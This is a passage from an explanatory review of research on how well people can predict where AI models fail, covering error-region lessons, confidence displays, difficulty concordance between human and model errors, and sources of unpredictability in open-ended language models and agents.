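On reviews and birds, workers with the AI and the messages did significantly better than workers with no AI, but not significantly better overall than workers with the AI alone, which is the comparison that tests whether the messages helped. On satellite photographs, the groups did not differ significantly, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time and could spot the AI's mistakes themselves. With only about 25 workers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

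The messages helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers. With the messages, they did as well as they did unaided.

The messages didn't help people correct the AI on reviews, though this should have been easy. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A worker who reversed the AI's answer whenever a message appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Accepting every answer would have got 22 right, and every group averaged fewer than that. Cabrera and colleagues think the workers didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. People can tell whether a review is fake only slightly more than half the time, so the workers couldn't rely much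 on their own judgement.

Workers who got messages about some cases also seemed to rely more on the AI in cases without one. A warning about one kind of case can therefore make people more confident about the rest. This helped here because the AI was nearly always right when there was no message. If GPT-4o's users took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety, they would mistake most of its errors for correct answers.

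### Confidence with every answer

If a model's confidence reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, users could accept the confident answers and check the others without learning any rule. Calibration alone doesn't ensure that separation. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well language models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, and reports AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

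Part of the problem may be that a language model's stated confidence isn't mainly an estimate of whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and state their confidence, and later to decide whether to give the user that answer or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in the same answers from a user, and finds them overconfident in their own.

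Even an imperfect confidence signal helps users, and it weakens the case for giving up accuracy to make errors predictable. In the payoff comparison, the scattered model was 95% accurate and earned its user 3.0 cents a case. Suppose it now marks 10% of its answers as doubtful, including 60% of its errors, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A user who overrides every doubtful answer earns 0.88 × 4 − 0.02 × 16 = 3.2 cents. The clustered model, which was 90% accurate, still earns 3.6 cents if its user catches every error, but that user must now catch 75% of its errors to match the scattered model, up from 62.5%.

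This calculation assumes that people use the confidence sensibly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives some support for that assumption. When the wording of a model's explanations matched its measured confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right, though they were generally still less well calibrated than the model.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people were not shown the model's uncertainty, and others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

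| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers that were right | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, which doesn't help when half its answers are wrong. People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step opened fewer links and searched the web less, as if the checking had already been done. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident, so the study tests displays that developers could easily build today, not displays with better estimates. Each display also used a different measure of uncertainty, which may explain some of the differences in their effects.

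People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

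Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, usually with a sign of confidence or a list of sources. These additions had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Because each person saw only one answer, the experiment can't show whether people would learn over time how far to trust these additions.

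Two weaknesses would remain even if everyone read confidence correctly. First, an error made with high confidence comes with no warning. In the payoff example, 2% of all cases are wrong without being flagged, and the user has less reason than before to check them. Yona and colleagues accept that such errors will persist until models know more. They want models to express doubt whenever they might answer differently if asked again, which would make the other errors less harmful. But a user who knows the error region can distrust any answer that falls in it, however confident the model is.

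The other weakness is that users see the model's confidence only when they get its answer. This hardly matters for a quick factual question, but a driver deciding whether to hand over control for a whole journey needs to know in advance which conditions are likely to make the system fail.

### Which approach suits which setting

Lessons make the most sense when people use the same model every day, its errors already follow a short rule, and users can do the work themselves where it fails. The traffic-light task came close to meeting these conditions. However, the developer has to teach every new user, and teach everyone again when an update changes where the model fails. If people have trouble telling which cases a rule covers but a computer can tell, the developer should put a warning beside those cases that says what to do about them.

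Showing users the model's confidence is the better choice for occasional users, who won't sit through lessons, and for systems that receive questions of every kind. It works best when asking is easy and users can check the doubtful answers.

The case for training the model is strongest when its errors are too scattered to teach in a short lesson and users must decide whether to use it before they see its output. Training can also be combined with teaching, since errors that follow a simpler pattern can be taught in a shorter lesson. But if the errors are scattered because the outcome depends on chance, training won't make them follow a rule either.

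A limited literature search found no study that compared training the model with teaching the user. Mozannar and colleagues and Cabrera and colleagues changed what users knew and left the model's errors as they were. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for the team's payoff but had no human participants. A proper comparison would need four groups of users. Two would work with the most accurate model, and two with a less accurate one trained to have a simple error region. One group in each pair would get lessons on where their model fails. If users who got lessons did as well with the most accurate model as with the other, developers would have little reason to give up accuracy for users they can teach.

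## Whether language models fail on what people find hard

Lessons, warnings and confidence scores give users new information about a model. But people already have a sense of which tasks are hard, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that they readily apply it to machines. If a model's errors fell on the tasks people find hard, users could predict them without being taught. The degree to which errors follow this pattern is called difficulty concordance.

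High concordance would be particularly useful in a general-purpose language model. A rule such as "wrong on red squares" applies to one narrow task, but users have some sense of how hard nearly any request is.

### Language models up to GPT-4

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on five kinds of task. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project. They dated from 2020 to 2023, with GPT-4 among the newest. Some had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

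| Task | What the model had to do | What made a question harder | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | More digits to carry | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | More letters | 1,570 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Less well-known cities | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer basic or graduate-level multiple-choice questions | People's own difficulty ratings | 1,544 |
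| Editing | Reformat or change a piece of text | Longer texts and bigger changes | 730 |

People recruited online estimated how hard the questions were. Zhou and colleagues used these estimates to put all five tasks on one scale, the percentage of people likely to fail. The sum 24427 + 7120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. Each model answered 15 different wordings of every question.

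The models' accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, usually with a strong correlation, so a user's sense of difficulty would have helped her predict which questions a model was likely to get wrong. But she could not have relied on the models even for easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty and still failed on some very simple ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Wording could also matter. For example, a model might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

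The more advanced models also avoided fewer questions. Raw models often produced text that didn't answer the question. Much of this was babble and not a choice to abstain, but users can easily recognise it as a failure. Models trained to follow instructions tended to give plausible wrong answers instead, so users lost that warning sign. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Ideally, a model would avoid more questions as they got harder, but few of the models did this, and then only weakly.

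In a second human study, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even when they could tell that a question was hard. This weakens the case for concordance. People may already know which questions are hard but need a lesson to make them check the answers to those questions more carefully.

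Zhou and colleagues suggested adding concordance to the training loss but did not try it. They left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, which they warned might behave differently. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later gathered dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Because these examples were selected, they can't show how common such failures are.

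### Ways to measure concordance

Researchers compare a model's errors with human difficulty in several ways, and the same model can look very different depending on the method. Zhou and colleagues used a concordance score, which measures how close a model comes to getting every question right up to some level of difficulty and every harder one wrong. If accuracy instead falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, the score is 100*x*/(*x* + 1), on a scale from 0 to 100, where *x* is the curve's steepest slope. The models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw ones but had lower concordance scores.

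Others use a correlation, or the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's error rate against the human error rate. One can also use the AUROC, treating each question's human difficulty as a forecast that the model will fail. The table applies these measures to four invented models, assuming that human error rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| What the model gets wrong | Error rate | Slope | Correlation | AUROC | Errors on the easiest fifth |
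|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest half of the questions | 50% | 1.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Each question as often as people do | 50% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 10% |
| The hardest 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0% |
| A random 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |

A model that fails only on the 5% of tasks people find hardest is perfectly concordant. Users could rely on it for everything else, and it would score perfectly on a measure of how closely success follows a step function of difficulty. But the slope of failure against difficulty, and the correlation between them, would be low, because both shrink when a model makes few errors. Comparing two models' slopes can therefore mislead if one is much more accurate.

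Researchers should also report how often a model fails on easy questions, because the other measures don't show it. The model that fails as often as people do has a slope of exactly 1, but it gets a tenth of the easiest questions wrong, compared with only a twentieth for the model with random errors.

All of these measures require data on how hard people find each question, and language models' estimates may be a poor substitute. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating what students find hard. The models' estimates tended to be similar to one another but different from the students' actual difficulties.

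### Reasoning models on a Korean exam

Newer evidence comes from *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), which collects 664 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam from 2014 to 2025. For 339 of these, the country's public educational broadcaster has published error rates based on the answers of a large share of examinees. These rates measure how often people failed, whereas the 2024 scale measured how often people thought others would fail.

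Park and colleagues tested models with reasoning turned off, when they had to answer immediately, and with it turned on. In some families this meant switching to a separate version of the model trained to reason. For each setting they fitted a line:

model's error rate = intercept + slope × examinees' error rate

The intercept is the error rate the line predicts for a question no examinee got wrong. A model that fails exactly as often as the examinees has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the slope is 0, human difficulty does not help predict the model's errors.

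| Model | Slope, reasoning off | Slope, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.18 | 0.01 | 98% or more |

Park and colleagues sort these results into three regimes. In the "no-reasoning" regime, a model fails on almost everything, so its line is high and fairly flat. In the "human-aligned" regime, the model fails more often than the examinees, but the slope is close to 1, so its error rate rises roughly in step with theirs. In the "below-cohort" regime, the slope is under 0.4 and the model does better than the examinees at every level of difficulty. Reasoning moved the small Qwen models from no-reasoning to human-aligned, and moved GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 from human-aligned to below-cohort.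 The boundaries are loose, since a slope of 0.63 counts as no-reasoning for Qwen3-VL-4B and as human-aligned for another small model.

Some of the published lines can't be right. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro's line has an intercept of −3.8 percentage points and a slope of 0.01, which implies a negative error rate on every question. With reasoning off, the lines for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply that each got at least a third of the questions right, but the paper's accuracy table gives 8.8% and 13.3%. The intercepts are therefore unreliable, and the slopes may not come from the same runs as the accuracies.

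The low slopes with reasoning on are still plausible, because they follow largely from high accuracy. A model that is right 93.2% of the time could have a slope of at most about 0.38, even if all its errors fell on the questions people find hardest (assuming again that human error rates are evenly spread). A slope below 0.4 therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped making more errors on questions people find harder.

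A fairer comparison allows for the number of errors. With evenly spread human error rates and a model error rate of *e*,

AUROC = 0.5 + slope / (12*e*(1 − *e*))

This gives about 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.68 for GPT-5.1. If the GPT-5.1 figures are right, a user who checked only the hardest quarter of the questions would catch about 44% of its errors, compared with 25% by checking a random quarter. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that difficulty was still somewhat useful for finding errors. Gemini 3 Pro made too few errors for a meaningful estimate.

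Across the models as a whole, human difficulty predicted accuracy less well with reasoning on. The examinees' error rates explained 27% of the variation in average accuracy between questions with reasoning off, and 18% with it on. But the models still did worse on questions that more examinees failed. With reasoning on, average accuracy was 83% on questions that up to half the examinees failed, 70% on those that between half and three-quarters failed, and 59% on those that more than three-quarters failed.

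A user of a frontier model therefore has far fewer errors to catch, but more than half of them may be on questions she wouldn't think to check. Reasoning also introduced a few errors on easier questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly answered a question that 38% of examinees got wrong when it used little reasoning, but failed in all five attempts when it used more. The model had reversals like this on 4 of 204 easier questions.

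Output length may be a better warning sign. With reasoning on, models wrote about 100 more tokens (words or pieces of words) for each extra percentage point of human error. Output length also predicted average accuracy better than the examinees' error rates did. If a model's output is unusually long for a question that looks easy, the user may have good reason to check the answer, though Park and colleagues didn't test this with users.

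Their data can't show whether the newest models have become safe on the easiest questions, because those are worth two points and the published error rates cover only questions worth three or four. The models also had to write their own answers to 203 questions that were multiple-choice for the examinees.

### A score that doesn't measure concordance

Park and colleagues also introduce a score called difficulty-aligned reasoning gain, or DRG, which is easy to mistake for a measure of concordance. They take the easiest and hardest tiers and calculate *S*, the share of questions in a tier on which the model fails more often than the examinees. The score compares how much reasoning reduces *S* in each tier:

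DRG = (*S*hard, off − *S*hard, on) − (*S*easy, off − *S*easy, on)

DRG measures a change when reasoning is turned on, while concordance describes where the model's errors lie. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had almost the same accuracy at their highest settings, 94.1% and 93.2%, but their DRG scores were −4 and +18 percentage points. Reasoning therefore helped GPT-5.1 more on the hard tier than on the easy one, and helped GPT-5 slightly more on the easy tier.

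The paper opens with an illustration of two models with these scores, in which the +18 model fails where people fail and the −4 model fails on questions people find easy. The formula implies the opposite. Suppose a model gets everything wrong without reasoning. If reasoning fixes all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, the remaining errors are all on hard questions, and DRG is 0 − 1, or −100 percentage points. If reasoning fixes only the hard questions, DRG is +100, although the model now fails only on the questions people find easy.

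Park and colleagues' check supports the formula over the illustration. Among 17 model families, those with a higher DRG tended to have a larger drop in slope when reasoning was on (*r* = −0.81). A high DRG therefore doesn't indicate that a model fails where people do.

### Easy words that models miss

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found only modest agreement between the words people find hard and the words language models miss in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players make words of four or more letters from a set of seven, always including one particular letter. Tuck and Verma compared how many of 10,000 players found each word in 58 daily puzzles with the words found by 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The configurations differed in model size and in how much reasoning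 they allowed.

The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, and was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Making the standard Qwen models bigger improved their results but hardly changed the correlation.

Models missed some words that were very easy for people. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it in 94% of their attempts. "Papa", "momma" and "illicit" showed similar gaps. High miss rates are not surprising, because 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen models, which missed most words of every kind. But the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, must have struggled with "data" too. Even if no Qwen model ever found it, they could have found it in at most about a quarter of their attempts.

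Most of the words on Tuck and Verma's list of extreme cases contain doubled or repeated letters. Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour letter sequences typical of English, but they didn't test this explanation. A list of extreme cases can't show how well repeated letters predict misses in general. If the pattern does hold more widely, users could learn it even though it has nothing to do with what people find hard. In Anthis and colleagues' terms, the frontier would be badly aligned but could still become clear.

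The human figures may make some words look easier than they are. The game offers optional hints, including how many words begin with each pair of letters, and the records don't separate players who used the hints from those who didn't.

### Other recent measurements

How closely models' failures match people's varies a lot between tasks. The match was close in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested people and reasoning models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for a set of facts. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters solved. Averaging over many models removes the quirks of each, so the match is likely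 to be weaker for a single model.

Larger models' results also agreed more closely with people's in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), a study of sentences that lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. *HUME* (2025) found a moderate rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation was calculated over whole tasks, so it might help users decide which tasks to give a model, but not which answers to check.

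When models and people find different questions hard, the cause is often something that matters to only one of them. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions if the answer had no Wikipedia article, while people did about as well as usual. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't check whether it has an article. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined how well language models mark pupils' short written answers. Models did not reliably mark worse on the questions where human markers disagreed. The paper suggests that human markers disagree when the marking rules are vague, whereas models often have trouble with children's spelling.

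Stronger models can also solve many problems that people can't. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Three people had also tried each puzzle, and models generally did better on the puzzles that more of them had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people had missed, and the researchers found no single feature that explained why. A user who distrusted the model on puzzles she couldn't solve would reject many correct answers.

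A question can also be hard without looking hard. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem about cause and effect caused people and models to make similar mistakes. That counts as concordance by most measures, because the models failed where people failed. But someone who falls for a trick question usually thinks she has answered it correctly, so she would have no reason to doubt a model that gave the same answer. For predicting errors, concordance with perceived difficulty therefore matters more than concordance with people's actual error rates.

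### When shared errors are a disadvantage

A model that fails where people fail is easier to predict, but its users may be unable to correct it. Suppose someone has 100 questions, 20 of which she recognises as hard. Working alone, she gets all the easy ones right and 5 of the hard ones, for a total of 85. She can use either of two models that are 80% accurate. The concordant model fails on exactly the hard questions, while the discordant one answers those correctly but fails on 20 of the easy ones.

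| What the user does | Concordant model | Discordant model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80 right | 80 right |
| Answers the hard questions herself | 85 right | 65 right |
| Knows where the model fails and answers those questions herself | 85 right | 100 right |

The concordant model never raises her score above what she could get alone, although it saves her the work on 80 questions. The discordant model can bring her to a perfect score, but only if she learns where it fails. If she relies on her sense of difficulty instead, she scores 65. With the concordant model, she can also reach 100 without learning anything about the model if she can pass the hard questions to a specialist who gets them all right.

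In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied how shared errors limit what a person can gain from an AI's advice. In their mathematical model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of a planned experiment. If the person knows how the two estimates relate to the truth, she can benefit from any information the AI adds to her own. But she usually doesn't know how good the AI is on a new task, so Byun and Wilder asked when she can use its estimate and be certain of doing better than she would alone.

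If the two sets of errors are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, she needs to know only that the AI's estimates rise with the truth by some minimum amount. She can then adjust her own estimate slightly towards whatever the AI adds and be sure to gain on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she has this guarantee only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her estimates that is noise)

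Here γ is the largest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.) Suppose δ is 0.5. If 60% of the variation in her estimates is noise, the guarantee holds for γ up to 0.3, but if only 20% is noise, it holds only up to 0.1. The more closely the AI's errors resemble hers, the noisier her own estimates must be before the AI is guaranteed to help.

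Byun and Wilder then compared real predictions by people and language models about future events and social science results, and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated. The correlation shrank, but didn't consistently disappear, when they instructed the models to look for factors that others might have missed. Byun and Wilder recommend training models explicitly to add information that people lack, which could conflict with training for concordance.

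The conflict is only partial, because errors can fall on the same questions but go in different directions. Two forecasters may both be far off about a close election, one too high and the other too low, so averaging their forecasts partly cancels their errors. Byun and Wilder's basic model assumes that errors are equally large on every question, so it describes whether errors go in the same direction but not whether they fall on the same questions. A language model could fail mainly on questions people find hard and still help with them if it failed in different ways from people. This is unlikely on trick questions with one tempting wrong answer, because both would tend to choose that answer.

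Language models seem to fail on some of the same questions as people, but their errors overlap more with those of other models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people answered 62.5% of questions about AI safety correctly, and a language model answered 65.3% correctly. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two different language models. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have been right 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between a committee and a model, and 75% when choosing between the two models. If human and model errors had been unrelated, the figure for a committee and a model would have been about 87%.

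The balance also differed by subject. People were relatively often right where the model was wrong on questions about AI systems that hide their aims, while the reverse was common on questions about bias and fairness. A model that failed mainly in subjects its users knew well would fail on questions they found easy. But because users can recognise a question's subject before they ask it, they could learn where the model failed and answer those questions themselves.

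## Why open-ended language models are harder to make predictable

People's sense of difficulty is only a partial guide to where language models fail, so a developer might try to train a language model to have a simple error region, as Bansal and colleagues proposed for classifiers. That proposal suits a setting like the simplest version of their assembly-line game, which met six conditions:

1. Each case had a short list of features that the user could see.
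2. Every output was either right or wrong.
3. The same case always led to the same result.
4. All users did the same job and received the same kinds of case.
5. A mistake on one case had no effect on the next.
6. Users learned at once whether the output was right.

An open-ended language model can break all six.

### Features that nobody has listed

A parsimony penalty counts conditions, so the developer must first decide which features a condition can use. On the assembly line, the features were properties such as colour, shape and size. Requests to a chatbot have no such list, so a developer could describe them by topic, length or any of the words in them, and each choice may give a different shortest rule for the same errors.

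Whether a model fails can depend on features of the input that no user would think to check. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on completing sentences with the name of the person receiving an object. Swapping one object phrase for another changed its accuracy by 85 percentage points. A rule about that phrase would be very short, but a user would have no reason to look for one.

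### Irrelevant material in an economics exam

Current models are far more capable than GPT-2, but details that shouldn't matter still affect their answers. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all in their default settings. Each problem came with and without a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looked relevant but had no bearing on the correct answer. Both versions came with and without a request for a full explanation. Every model answered all four forms of each problem five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

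The models answered 58.7% of the clean problems correctly. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce this loss. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall. They lost 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode, but this difference was not statistically significant.

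In a separate request, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the problems by the model's rating of the clean version. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model's own rating | Right, clean version | Right, with irrelevant passage | Share of right answers lost | Never solved in clean form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (1.0–4.0) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% | 14.2% |
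| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% | 20.4% |
| Hardest (7.6–9.5) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% | 42.3% |

The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models rated easiest. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that never solves a problem without the passage can't do worse with it. When Akimitsu excluded those cases, the link between rating and lost accuracy was only marginally significant, and it was not significant under stricter cut-offs. Those cases don't affect the share of right answers lost, which still falls from 26% to 16% as rated difficulty rises. The pattern is therefore probably real, but weaker than the raw differences suggest.

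The ratings also predicted success poorly, with a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy on the clean problems. A user who didn't use a model for the problems in its hardest group would give up about a sixth of all problems, and accuracy on the rest would rise from 60% to only about 65%. The models rated the versions with the irrelevant passage as slightly easier, by 0.18 points, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.071). However, these were ratings of the problem, and a model might be less sure of its answer after working it out.

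The rule "the model is wrong when the problem contains irrelevant material" has only one condition, but it predicts failure badly. The models were wrong on about 54% of problems with the irrelevant passage and 41% of those without it. Workers in the assembly-line game barely improved even when the gap was much wider. A user could instead delete irrelevant material before asking, as the StarCraft players worked around their helper's failures, but she must already understand the problem fairly well to know what is irrelevant.

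### Answers that are partly right

Suppose a model summarises a report in ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being accurate. If a summary fails whenever it contains a mistake, about 40% of summaries fail. If one mistake is acceptable, only about 9% fail. The same model's error region is therefore more than four times as large under the stricter standard.

Even on the economics exam, which had short, verifiable answers, the measured success rate depended on the grading standard. On clean problems where the prompt asked for an explanation, 62.2% of responses had the right final answer, but only 57.9% had reasoning that matched the reference solution. GPT-5.5 often answered these prompts without an explanation, which Akimitsu counted as a reasoning failure even when the answer was right. Two language model judges agreed on 97.6% of the final answers they both marked, but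 they would probably agree less often about a cover letter or a business plan.

Some apparent errors are caused by the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked seven models the same questions with 12 sets of instructions. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When another language model judged the meaning of the written answers instead, the standard deviation across the 12 sets fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) likewise found that gaps between English and Spanish scores narrowed when the scoring used the best of several phrasings of each answer, including for open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters.

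Answer keys can be wrong too. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent. If a developer used that test to train a model to have a simple error region, the developer would be simplifying a pattern that comes partly from mistakes in the key.

### The same request twice

A conventional classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because small differences in how servers process requests can change the result. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting.

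Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The researchers used the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general research skills. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, the consistency score for a task is

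(2*p* − 1)²

An agent's score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one attempt in five differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87 for the agents. With five attempts per task, a score of 0.87 means that the outcome varied on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, while 0.55 means that it varied on 47% to 70%. On those tasks, even someone who knew everything about the request could not have predicted for certain whether the agent would succeed.

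Changes in wording add more variation. On the addition problems from the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, a model could succeed with one wording and fail with another. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning, and the 15 agents retained between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. These figures probably understate how much the error region changes, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports both gains and losses after rewording questions for two small models.

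Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of marking. Their data support this for average scores but not for individual questions. People marked answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, again with 12 sets of instructions. On an easy science test, 86% of the questions got the same verdict every time, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. A stable average is useful to a developer comparing models, but not to a user deciding whether to trust the answer to her question. The models in this check, Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, are old, and newer ones may well vary less on the same questions.

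### Users who choose their own questions

A chatbot serves both experts and laypeople, and a rule that seems simple to an expert can look arbitrary to a layperson. If a model failed only on economics problems where a consumer should spend her whole budget on one good, an economist might see the pattern but a first-year student would not. A developer with millions of users can't choose one set of features that makes the errors simple for all of them to describe.

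Users also choose their questions partly by what they have seen the model do, so Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *h* is question *x*'s share of all requests. Because *h* depends on the model, a better model can have a worse record in use, as in the calculus example. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two such models, some pattern of use would produce this reversal, as long as neither model is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show that such patterns are common.

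A model's error rate can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose it summarises 98% of short documents correctly and 80% of long ones. At first, nine in ten requests are for short documents, and 3.8% of summaries are wrong. Users are pleased with the results and start sending more long documents. Once these make up half of requests, the error rate is 11%. An error region that the developer chose to suit the early requests may no longer suit the later ones.

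### Mistakes that spread through a long task

On the assembly line, a mistake on one object didn't affect the next. But an agent that misunderstands a request may search for the wrong thing and base the rest of its work on what it finds. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is why rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, while in a research task the error can grow. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Users can predict that long tasks are risky, but not which ones will fail.

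Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random by splitting it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If a model completes a task 70% of the time, its average squared error is 0.3, made up of 0.09 bias² and 0.21 variance. No forecaster can remove the variance, which makes up 70% of the error. This random share is zero for a model that always fails, so it doesn't rise just because a task is hard.

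For most tasks, Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 attempts from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The random share grew with the length of the reasoning on science questions and with the number of actions on programming tasks. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was less predictable, with a higher random share than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same.

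### Feedback that comes late or never

The assembly-line workers saw their losses at once, but someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may not learn that it was wrong until months later, if ever. Often the error isn't apparent from the answer itself. In the economics exam, the irrelevant passage barely changed how often responses contained an explanation (93.2% without it, 92.4% with it) or how often the final answer followed from the reasoning shown (85.9% and 84.6%). Responses to the misleading versions also arrived about 12% sooner, so a user who treated slow responses as a sign of trouble would have missed these errors.

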